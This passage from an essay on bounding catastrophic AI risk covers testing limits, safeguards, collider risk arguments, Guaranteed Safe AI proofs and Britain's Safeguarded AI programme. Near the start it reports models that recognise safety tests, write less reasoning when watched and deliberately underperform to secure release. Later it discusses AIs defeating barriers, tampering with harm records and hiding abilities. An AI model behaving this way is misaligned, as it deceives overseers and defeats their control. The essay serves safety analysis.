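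Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell that it was in a safety test about half the time. The formula assumes that a system is as likely to fail in a test as in use. That assumption no longer has much support, although recognizing a test doesn't mean that a model would behave worse outside it. If Astra passed 10,000 tests but recognized half of them, a tester might discard that half and claim a bound of $3/5{,}000$, or about one in 1,700, from the rest. This weaker bound would hold only if the remaining tests were typical of real use. If a model misbehaved only when it was confident that nobody was testing it, the 5,000 tests in which it was unsure might include no relevant cases, and more tests of the same kind would not help.

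The tester would also have to know which tests to discard. One way is to read the model's written reasoning, but Rodriguez says Astra wrote much less of it when told that someone was reading. She adds that researchers have caught other models deliberately doing badly on tests when a good result would have stopped their release. So the problem affects tests of what a model can do as well as tests of whether it behaves safely.

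### Simple safeguards around the AI

Engineers may not need to certify the AI if they can certify something simpler around it. Littlewood and colleagues recommend this for ordinary software, because defences outside a program reduce how much depends on it. If all the main flight computers on a Boeing 777 fail, the pilots' commands go directly to the control surfaces as analogue signals. If those signals are lost too, the pilots still have a separate mechanical link to a few surfaces. An AI autopilot could be backed up in a similar way by a small conventional program that checks each manoeuvre against fixed limits on speed, height and angle, and hands control to an ordinary autopilot if the AI exceeds one.

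This is a good answer for AI with a narrow job, and it would let regulators approve some machines long before anyone can bound the failure rate of a neural network. It requires engineers to describe the danger in terms a simple program can check, and to provide a safe action for the system to take when the check fails. A reactor can shut down, but an aircraft, as Littlewood and colleagues note, is safe only once it has stopped on the ground, so its backup has to be good enough to land it.

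For general AI, the danger is much harder to describe. A simple program can stop an AI from opening a valve too far, but it can't tell whether a thousand lines of code or a piece of business advice is a step towards loss of control. A checker that could judge this would have to be nearly as capable as the AI, and somebody would have to certify the checker too. Developers could instead use simple barriers to cut the AI off from the internet, other computers and money. These would be easier to verify, but they would remove much of what makes the system worth building. A power switch is the simplest safeguard, but it works only if somebody knows when to use it and can still reach it.

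The other difficulty is that an AI's failures and those of its safeguards may not be independent. A software fault at Sizewell doesn't make the hard-wired backup more likely to fail, so engineers can multiply the two probabilities. Suppose an AI misbehaves on one task in 1,000, and a barrier around it fails one time in 10,000 when engineers test it against ordinary faults. Multiplying gives one in 10 million. But if a misbehaving AI searches for a way round the barrier and succeeds a tenth of the time, the true figure is one in 10,000, which is 1,000 times worse. To measure that success rate, engineers would have to test the barrier against an AI that was trying to defeat it, and be sure that the AI was really trying.

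## The Trinity test and the Large Hadron Collider

Before the first atomic bomb test, and again before two particle colliders started up, physicists asked whether the experiment might destroy the world. They couldn't find out by testing, and they had no accident record to consult because a single accident would have killed everyone, so they had to rely on argument.

### Igniting the air

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked colleagues at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If a bomb started this reaction and it heated the nearby air enough to continue, it could spread through the whole atmosphere. The scientists also considered fusion between nitrogen and hydrogen from water vapour, according to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024). Robert Oppenheimer, who would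 soon head the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, reported the possibility of igniting the atmosphere to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction was "just incredibly unlikely", as he later told the journalist John Horgan in an interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller calculation in a Los Alamos report, LA-602. They compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that practically every pair that touched would react. Even then, the air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature. The margin was smallest at around 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. To heat enough air to that temperature, a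 bomb would have to split every atom in about 1,500 tonnes of fuel. The Trinity bomb, which the Los Alamos scientists exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, split about one kilogram.

This argument is persuasive and contains no probabilities. The physicists put an upper limit on the energy the reaction could gain and showed that the limit was too low. But their report is dated August 1946, a year after the test. Even then, as Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, they allowed a "distant probability" of some more complicated kind of burning and called for further work, because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Teller had told a colleague in October 1945 that the risk was greater at the first test, when the scientists had to extrapolate further from what they knew.

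### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *American Weekly*. By her account, he had decided that the test should go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was no more than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less. If so, this was a very early numerical limit on the risk of extinction, and a lenient one. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk meant 6,900 expected deaths. The limit is also 300 times the risk that Russell would allow in a year, although Compton was deciding about a single test, during a war, when he feared that Germany might build the bomb first.

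There are good reasons to doubt the story. Kent finds nothing in LA-602 from which anyone could derive a probability. When he asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe had earlier written that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton, and he told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. The number has also changed in the retelling, with Horgan giving it as one in three million.

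But Compton never publicly corrected the article, as far as Kent knows, and Kent infers that he probably did say it. Bethe and Kent could both be right. Compton may have felt sure the risk was tiny and picked three in a million to express that. Readers would then have mistaken his degree of belief for the result of a calculation.

### Cosmic rays

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people worried that the collisions might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth.

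The physicist Frank Wilczek had called this "not plausible" in a magazine, but his comments prompted many press inquiries. Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to report on the danger (*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, 2016). They concluded in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" a catastrophe, and they saw no reason for delay.

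Part of their case was that such collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many of them with more energy than a collider can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, applied this argument to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They calculated that past cosmic-ray collisions were equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC research programmes on the Earth, a billion on the Sun, and $10^{31}$ on all the stars in the visible universe.

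The Earth's survival alone is weaker evidence than it sounds. By the skating warden's rule, 100,000 programmes without a disaster give a bound of

$$\frac{3}{100{,}000} = 3 \times 10^{-5}$$

for the next one. At that level of risk, the expected toll would be about 200,000 deaths. The Sun's survival lowers the bound to three in a billion, so the argument depends mostly on the stars.

The cosmic-ray argument also assumes that a collider's products behave like those of cosmic rays. A cosmic ray hits a nearly stationary target, so anything it creates moves at great speed and might pass straight through the Earth. A collider's beams meet head-on and could create something slow enough to stay. The physicists therefore had to show that a dangerous object made by cosmic rays would also have stopped somewhere and done visible damage.

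In 2005, Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found another gap. Nobody would be left on a destroyed planet to notice, so people would always find that their own planet had survived, however common such disasters were. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem by considering when the Earth formed. If planets were often destroyed, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded, five years after RHIC started running, that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year. Tegmark has since called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant" for losing control of their systems.

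### An argument in layers

The argument that colliders wouldn't cause a black-hole disaster changed even more. In 1999 Wilczek gave theoretical reasons why existing accelerators couldn't make black holes, but developments in string theory later undermined them. CERN's reviewers argued in 2003 that any black hole would evaporate almost at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, although nobody had observed this effect directly. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that by 2008 the reviewers were relying on evidence from cosmic rays instead.

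Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made the new argument in three parts. They first gave reasons to expect tiny black holes to evaporate. Any that didn't evaporate should at least keep their electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun long ago, without any visible harm. Even if black holes were both stable and neutral, very dense stars would have stopped those made by cosmic rays. Fast-growing black holes would have destroyed such stars long before the stars reached their observed ages, and slow-growing ones would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it.

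### The limit that nobody set

The Brookhaven panel and a group at CERN also put numbers on the strangelet risk. The CERN group's main bound was two in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years, or two in a billion per year, which is a fifth of Russell's limit for AI. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, argued that the bound was still too high to be reassuring, and that nobody had seriously asked how improbable a catastrophe had to be before an experiment could go ahead.

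He multiplied the bound by the world's population, then about six billion, and got an expected toll of up to 120 deaths. He doubted that any government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The head of the CERN group called this multiplication "absurd". Yet the group had claimed that the bound made RHIC safe to run for 500 million years, even though at two in a billion per year we should expect the Earth to be destroyed once in that time.

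The Brookhaven panel originally wrote that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The panel withdrew the remark after Kent objected, and refined its calculation to about one in 100,000 under the same pessimistic assumptions. But as Kent understands it, the US government had authorized the experiments partly on the basis of the first version.

Kent was careful to say that these figures were bounds, and that the true risk might well be zero. But when someone offers only a bound as reassurance, he argued, we should ask whether we would go ahead if the risk were that high. To find an acceptable level, he turned to British policy on nuclear waste, which treated a risk of one in a million per year as too high for an event that might kill about five people. Killing everyone is roughly a billion times worse, so the acceptable risk should be a billion times lower:

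$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-9} = 10^{-15} \text{ per year.}$$

Counting future generations lowered it to $10^{-22}$. His first figure is ten million times stricter than Russell's limit. It comes from scaling the tolerable frequency to the death toll, as does the extension of the British accident criterion to extinction, so the exact number deserves little weight.

Some people at the laboratories suggested a simpler test, under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is lower than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more people die of natural causes. He accepted that an experiment's benefits might justify some risk, but thought its supporters should then make that case openly instead of calling the risk negligible.

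His most useful proposal for AI is that society should agree on a limit well before anyone plans the experiment, and that experts with no stake in the outcome should join the debate. CERN did not follow this advice in 2008, when four of the five people who wrote the LHC safety review worked in its theory division.

### When the argument is wrong

Kent asked whether the bounds were low enough. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked whether anyone should believe them. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

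$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion, there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and the risk would be one in 1,000 if it did. Then

$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}.$$

The risk is 1,000 times higher than the report claims, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Claiming a much lower probability would barely change the result. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. With the same two chances of one in 1,000, the risk would still be about one in a million.

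A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The CERN group needed about 30 steps to reach its strangelet bound, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to about 0.3%. Experts also make mistakes when they know that lives are at stake. In 1954 the Los Alamos designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked how one form of lithium in the fuel would behave, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

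It is much harder to estimate the risk if the argument is flawed. Even if a paper about strangelets contained an arithmetical error, physicists would still have other reasons to doubt that strangelets exist. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the gap they had found, their bound on the risk was lower than the CERN group's. One in 1,000 therefore looks high for the colliders, although Ord and colleagues are right that nobody has shown what the figure should be. Ord and colleagues concluded that the LHC's safety report should not be the final word.

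They also considered the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. That is possible, but a risk of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it could rise by far more. Their own reasoning might also be flawed, but even if there were a 90% chance that the report's figure of one in a billion should be taken at face value, the remaining 10% chance that the risk is one in a million would raise the overall figure to about one in 10 million.

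### A claim of one in 100 million for AI

Suppose an AI developer presents an argument that the risk from its system is below Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year. If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be the 1% per year implied by Hubinger's estimate, the possibility of a flaw contributes

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-5} \text{ per year,}$$

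which is 1,000 times the limit. To bring this remainder down to the limit, the developer would need an argument with at most a one in a million chance of a serious flaw. Few arguments outside mathematics are that reliable.

The result depends heavily on how dangerous AI would be if the argument failed. For someone who puts that risk at one in 100,000 per year, a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the argument is just low enough to meet the limit. People who accept the same limit can therefore disagree by a factor of 1,000 about how reliable the developer's argument has to be. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the related point that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so there is little force here in the worry that taking tiny probabilities seriously would prohibit almost everything.

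Developers can reduce the remainder by offering several arguments. If each of three arguments has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. If the annual risk in that case is 1%, the remainder is one in 100 million per year. Ord and colleagues recommend using several arguments, checking every calculation independently, and having a separate team try to demonstrate the danger.

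As with backup systems in aircraft, the multiplication is valid only if the arguments don't share a weakness. The layers of the black-hole argument do unusually well in this respect. A black hole would lose its charge through much the same physics that would make it evaporate. If black holes turned out not to evaporate, they would probably keep their charge too, so the discovery that refuted the first layer would strengthen the next. An AI developer might combine arguments based on behavioural tests, an examination of the system's internal workings and barriers around it. A system that could hide its abilities might defeat the tests and lead engineers to make the barriers too weak, so all these arguments could fail for the same reason.

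The collider physicists could also check their arguments against evidence from nature. Cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions long before anyone built an accelerator, and astronomers could look for the damage. No comparable evidence exists for AGI. The closest natural case is probably the appearance of human beings, which happened once and harmed many other species.

The Trinity physicists had no such record to use in their calculation, but they understood the physics well enough to work from a worst case. They didn't know how often nitrogen nuclei would fuse, but they knew roughly how large the nuclei were, and so how often they could collide. AI researchers have no accepted theory that relates a system's design to what it will try to do, so they can't yet identify which quantity to set to its most dangerous value.

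## Guaranteed Safe AI: deriving a bound by proof

A developer who can't predict what an AI system will try to do might still be able to check what its actions would cause. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a family of methods based on this idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their co-authors include Russell, Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. For at least the most dangerous systems, the group wants to replace testing with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification.

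Guaranteed Safe AI has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the environment responds to the AI system's actions. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It should include the level of risk society tolerates, ideally chosen by public deliberation. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

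Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. This suggests that better theory could make AI safer too, but it is less reassuring about whether the theory will come in time, because engineers learned some of theirs from the bridges that fell.

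### A controller for a chemical plant

Suppose two chemicals react in a vessel and give off heat. An AI system decides how fast to feed them in and how much to cool the mixture. Above 180 °C the reaction could run out of control and burst the vessel, so the safety specification is that the temperature never exceeds 180 °C.

The plant's engineers write the world model as a few limits. The temperature can rise by at most 4 °C a minute. The thermometer takes a reading every minute and is accurate to within 2 °C. If someone closes the feed and turns the cooling up fully, the temperature starts to fall within three minutes. As long as the plant stays within these limits, the engineers don't have to predict the temperature at any moment or give probabilities for how fast it will rise.

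They then put a simple guard between the AI and the valves. When the thermometer shows 160 °C or more, the guard overrides the AI, closes the feed and turns on full cooling. The worst case is a true temperature of almost 162 °C that the thermometer shows as just under 160 °C, followed by a minute of heating before the next reading and three more before the cooling takes effect:

$$160 + 2 + 4 + (3 \times 4) = 178\,°\text{C}.$$

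That is below 180 °C, so the plant meets its specification. The proof doesn't depend on which settings the AI chooses. It would hold even if the AI were trying to burst the vessel, provided the AI could reach the valves only through the guard. The company could also replace the AI every few months without a new proof.

In the model, the risk of exceeding 180 °C is zero. In the real plant it isn't, because the model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to allow for this. If the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a system with a proof of safety for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. A year has 525,600 minutes, so if $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion per minute, the bound on the annual risk is

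$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{525{,}600} \approx 5.3 \times 10^{-4},$$

or about one in 1,900. To bring it down to one in 100 million, the engineers would have to show that their model fails less than once in about 50 trillion minutes.

They would have to get $\varepsilon$ from experience and judgement, and showing that a model almost never fails is as hard as showing it for a program. With the proof, they need evidence about the plant instead of the AI. That is progress, because engineers have run many similar vessels and heat will behave the same way next year. But a supplier might deliver a chemical that reacts faster than the model allows, or a worker might disconnect the thermometer. The AI might also release a toxic gas while keeping the temperature below 180 °C, and the proof would still be valid because the specification doesn't cover toxic gas.

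### From one vessel to the world

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

World models range from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 there is no model, only assumptions hidden in the AI's training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 2, an AI learns models of cause and effect, which people can test against those in the scientific literature. At level 3, human experts audit these models in full. Level 4 requires a proof that the model follows from the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification covers every possible world. The plant's list of limits would be level 3.

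Specifications range from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in all contexts. Level 2 is a rule in ordinary language that an AI interprets, and level 3 is a hand-written limit on one property, such as the plant's temperature. Higher levels use neural networks to recognize human concepts, or combine many smaller rules that an AI wrote and people audited. At level 6, people write comprehensive safety rules in formal language themselves.

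Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly thorough kinds of testing, including automated searches for inputs that make the system misbehave. At levels 6 and 7 the search would cover every possible input if it ran forever, but if it stops earlier, the tester can't calculate how much remains unchecked. That calculation becomes possible at level 8. At level 9 the verifier proves an upper limit on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for a person to read. Dalrymple and colleagues think that strong guarantees require level 8 or above. The plant's one-line sum reaches level 10, mainly because the problem is easy.

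For general AI, the hardest thing to model is people. An accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an AGI, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out. They suggest giving each person a range of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and proving that the system is safe for all of them. The plant's engineers treated the heating rate this way. This approach could work well for a household robot that has to stop before it hits anyone, wherever they walk, but it would work much less well for a system that gives advice, because people can do so many things with advice that the verifier would have to reject nearly all of it.

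### Acting on the worst plausible theory

The plant's engineers had a single model, but in less familiar situations several models may fit the evidence. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how a guard could bound the risk without knowing which model is right.

Suppose an AI proposes an action. One theory of how the world works has a probability of 0.95 and gives the action a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm. Another has a probability of 0.05 and gives it a 0.2 chance. The average is

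$$0.95 \times 10^{-6} + 0.05 \times 0.2 \approx 0.01.$$

A guard that allows actions with a risk of harm up to 0.05 would approve this one if it used the average, 0.01. But neither theory predicts that figure. If the second theory is correct, the risk is 0.2, so a cautious guard uses that number and blocks the action.

The guard can't take every conceivable theory into account, because any action ends in disaster under some theory. Bengio and colleagues therefore rank the theories by their probability given the data so far. They keep a theory only if it has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. In the example, the pessimistic theory is kept if $\alpha$ is 0.05 or less. With a higher $\alpha$, the guard would drop it and use a risk of one in a million.

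To choose $\alpha$, they use a mathematical result about the true theory. Because that theory produced the data, the data are unlikely to count heavily against it. The chance that its probability ever falls below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. So if

$$\alpha < \delta \times P(\text{true theory at the start}),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the guard never drops the true theory, and the highest risk among the theories it keeps is a valid upper bound. If the true theory started with a probability of 0.5 and we accept a 5% chance of error, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.025, which is low enough to keep the pessimistic theory.

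Russell's limit would be far more demanding. The bound can fail with probability $\delta$, which plays the same role as the chance of a flawed argument in Ord and colleagues' formula. To keep the risk over one year below one in 100 million, $\delta$ would have to be below that too, and $\alpha$ below five in a billion. The guard would then have to block any action that was too dangerous according to any theory with more than a five-in-a-billion chance of being true, which would probably rule out almost anything useful. There is also no guarantee if the true theory started with a probability of zero because nobody had included it. An analyst who left out the tsunami at Fukushima could have missed the accident even after applying this method correctly.

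Bengio and colleagues tested their guards in a computer game with ten levers. Each lever paid a random reward, and the average rewards depended on a hidden pattern of ten zeros and ones, which allowed up to 1,024 theories. The machine exploded if a reward was too high, so an agent that pursued rewards also risked an explosion. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns each.

When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the guard rejected nearly every lever, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When $\alpha$ was close to one, the guard rejected few levers and the agent often died. In between, the guard did about as well as one that used the average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. With a high $\alpha$, the guard's danger estimates were also usually too low for levers that had a 50% chance of exploding. The formula gives 95% confidence in this game only if $\alpha$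 is below about 0.00005, which is presumably well into the range where the guard blocks almost everything.

Many agents died even under a guard with access to the hidden pattern when it allowed a 10% risk per turn, because taking that risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

The cautious guard does have an advantage if an AI might tamper with the records of harm. Until someone tampers, the data fit "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" equally well, so the records can't show which of the two a guard should prevent. With a small enough $\alpha$, the cautious guard keeps both theories, so it can block the first attempt at tampering if tampering itself counts as harm under the true theory.

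Bengio and colleagues list several problems they have not solved, including how to calculate the probabilities for realistic theories, which are too large and numerous to compare one by one. They suggest training a neural network to estimate the probabilities. But this network would be a second black box whose errors somebody would have to bound, and the AI that proposes actions might learn to exploit its mistakes.

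### Can anyone model the world or define harm?

In a 2024 essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, Andrew Dickson argued that a proof about the physical world is only a proof about a model of it. He doubted that any model of something as complicated as a human body could be good enough to support a strong guarantee. Defenders of the approach answered critics on the same forum in 2025, but Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied to this objection in their paper.

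Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI say that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so a poor model gives a weak guarantee instead of a falsely strong one. They are right, and Bengio's guard shows how this might work. But a guard that accounts for enough uncertainty may allow almost no actions.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also argues that an AI could take over only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires a good understanding of the world, and that if an AI can understand the world that well, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI might know enough to carry out one harmful plan without anyone knowing enough to rule out every such plan. The AI's understanding may also be in a form that people can't audit.

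Dalrymple and colleagues' best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. If no model is good enough to prove that a system is safe, they doubt that any other method could ensure its safety. But this reply doesn't show that their approach will work. If Dickson is right about the models, and Dalrymple and colleagues are right to doubt the other methods, no developer of AGI could meet Russell's limit.

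Defining harm is a separate difficulty. The paper's appendix says an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a medicine that only partly works, although the standard treatment is available and works better. The doctor has done no harm if the default is no treatment, but has done harm if the default is the standard treatment. Somebody would have to choose the default for every kind of situation a general AI might face.

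A developer could use something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints from users, but an AI could keep that number low by making it difficult to complain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications may therefore need to be highly accurate, especially for systems that are good at planning, but they reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of the goal.

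Some useful specifications are much simpler. Engineers could try to prove that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain pathogens, or that an AI chip stops working outside a permitted region or after a set time. Such guarantees could remove some of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, without anyone having to define harm in general. Even together, they would not bound the probability of losing control, because nobody knows whether the list of dangers is complete.

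### Is verification too hard to compute?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that mathematics rules out this approach. Yao claims that checking whether an AI system is safe is "coNP-complete". One bad case is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but showing that it is safe requires excluding every bad case. No known method solves all coNP-complete problems quickly, and the number of cases doubles with each extra yes-or-no input. A system with 300 such inputs has more possible cases than there are atoms in the observable universe. Yao adds that as AI becomes more capable, society will demand lower error rates while checking becomes harder.

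However, this result applies to a verifier that has to handle any system a flexible design could produce. A regulator doesn't need such a verifier, because it could require developers to supply the proof and refuse any system without one. No general method can tell whether every program will eventually stop, but a programmer can easily write one that obviously does, such as a loop that counts down from ten. Similarly, the engineers needed only one line of arithmetic for the plant's guard, however complicated the AI behind it might be.

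The regulator's job would also be easier than the developer's, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof. People have to trust only that program, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read.

Yao also claims that safe systems make up a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. Aeroplanes are also a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a hundred tonnes of metal, but engineers can build them because they don't arrange the metal at random.

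The answer to Yao is to build only systems that someone can verify, which means giving up all others, however useful. Yao lists giving them up as one of the remaining options, along with accepting an unverified risk and inventing new safety methods. Engineers may be able to verify powerful AI, or only systems much weaker than AGI. Complexity theory doesn't settle which, and a rule that allowed only verified systems would halt AGI development until somebody found out.

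### What a proof costs

The best-known example of verified software is seL4, a small kernel, the part of an operating system that controls access to the computer's memory and hardware. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, including building the tools for it, while designing and writing the kernel took about two. It ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of code. Even if the effort grew only in proportion to the code, verifying a million lines this way would take about 2,300 person-years.

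The effort was clearly worth it for some purposes. In a project run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, engineers installed seL4 on an unmanned helicopter. Professional hackers could not reach the flight controls even after the engineers gave them access to another part of the onboard computer.

AI could make proofs take far less work to write. Letting an AI write them is unusually safe, because the checker rejects a proof that doesn't work, however persuasive the AI is. In September 2025 the company Math, Inc. announced that its AI system Gauss had taken three weeks to finish a machine-checked proof of the strong prime number theorem, a result about how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had spent about 18 months on the project and only partly finished it, although Gauss relied on guidance from human experts. Proofs about working software pose different difficulties, since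 programs are often messy and nobody may have written down exactly what they should do.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice may be Britain's Safeguarded AI programme. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, launched it in 2024 under David Dalrymple. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the budget as £59 million. ARIA planned to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy with mathematical guarantees of safety. It hoped this would persuade people to allow powerful AI to run only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

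ARIA had planned to pay a team to develop AI that could use the programme's new mathematical tools, but it cancelled this part in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the latest frontier models had all been more capable than he expected, so he thought commercial developers would soon provide many of the abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to the tools. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple favoured a verified firewall for critical infrastructure such as power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once ran over dedicated wires now use the internet.

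Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, then took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised statement of the programme's aims from May 2026, she judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA is spending £22 million on eight new projects to test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in everyday use. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The projects should show whether AI can reduce the cost of proofs like seL4's, which is not yet known. No general-purpose AI system yet has a proven bound on the harm it could cause.

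ARIA began by trying to limit what powerful AI can do and now mostly tries to protect other systems from it. It changed course because AI improved faster than it had expected and international agreement looked further away, so the change doesn't show that gatekeepers can't work. A supporter of a halt could fairly argue that the original plan needed more time, which a halt would provide.

### What a proof leaves to its assumptions

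The original seL4 proof covered the C code. It assumed that the compiler translated that code correctly, that a few hundred lines in a lower-level language were correct, and that the hardware worked as its makers described. The researchers stated these assumptions, and later work removed some.

Hardware is a serious gap in these proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the machines they run on. In many memory chips, for example, a program can change data it has no permission to write to by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows. The machine then no longer behaves as the proof assumes, although the mathematics is still correct.

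In 2023 Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed extending proofs down to the hardware. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, engineers would start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a proof from physics that it meets its specification. A device might also erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with it. Engineers would combine these parts into larger systems and use the parts' proofs to build proofs for those systems. Where they could, they would replace neural networks with ordinary programs, which are easier to prove things about. AI would extract some of these programs from the networks themselves.

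The title of their paper calls this "the only path to controllable AGI". Proof would remove many assumptions about computers, but far fewer about the world outside them. Even a verifier that knew the physical laws perfectly couldn't determine whether a new molecule is poisonous without also knowing facts about human cells. A proof about an AI's code would no longer apply once the AI had designed a successor, unless someone could prove something about the successor too.

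As AI takes over writing proofs, mistakes will matter most in the specifications and assumptions, which Ammann thinks people will still have to understand and audit. A developer's certificate might give a risk of one in 100 million "relative to the world model", and a regulator would then need to ask how likely the model is to be wrong. In the chemical plant, that possibility accounted for the entire annual risk of one in 1,900.

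This would still be an improvement on today's situation. Outsiders can do little to check a company's assurance that its system passed the tests, but they could challenge each assumption on a written list. Rival governments could run the same checker on each other's proofs without trusting each other, although they would also need evidence that each proof applied to the system actually in use.

Operators can also watch for signs that an assumption has failed. If the temperature in the vessel rose by 5 °C in one minute, the world model would be wrong, and the guard could shut the plant down without waiting for 160 °C. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such monitoring and a trusted backup that can bring the system to a safe state. They also suggest approving a system only for a limited time, after which it has to stop unless the verifier approves it again. These precautions work only if the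 first sign of trouble comes early enough for people to act.

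## Proving that alignment survives self-improvement

An airline that buys an aircraft gets the design that regulators certified, and the manufacturer needs new approval for any important change. A self-improving AI system would keep changing after certification, so a regulator who had checked the original would know little about the system in use a year later. A useful proof would have to cover every later generation, including systems nobody had thought of yet.

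Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a simplified version of this problem in a 2013 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle". They called agents "tiling" if each one can approve a successor much like itself, by analogy with identical tiles that can cover a floor of any size.

### Why a system can't vouch for all its own proofs

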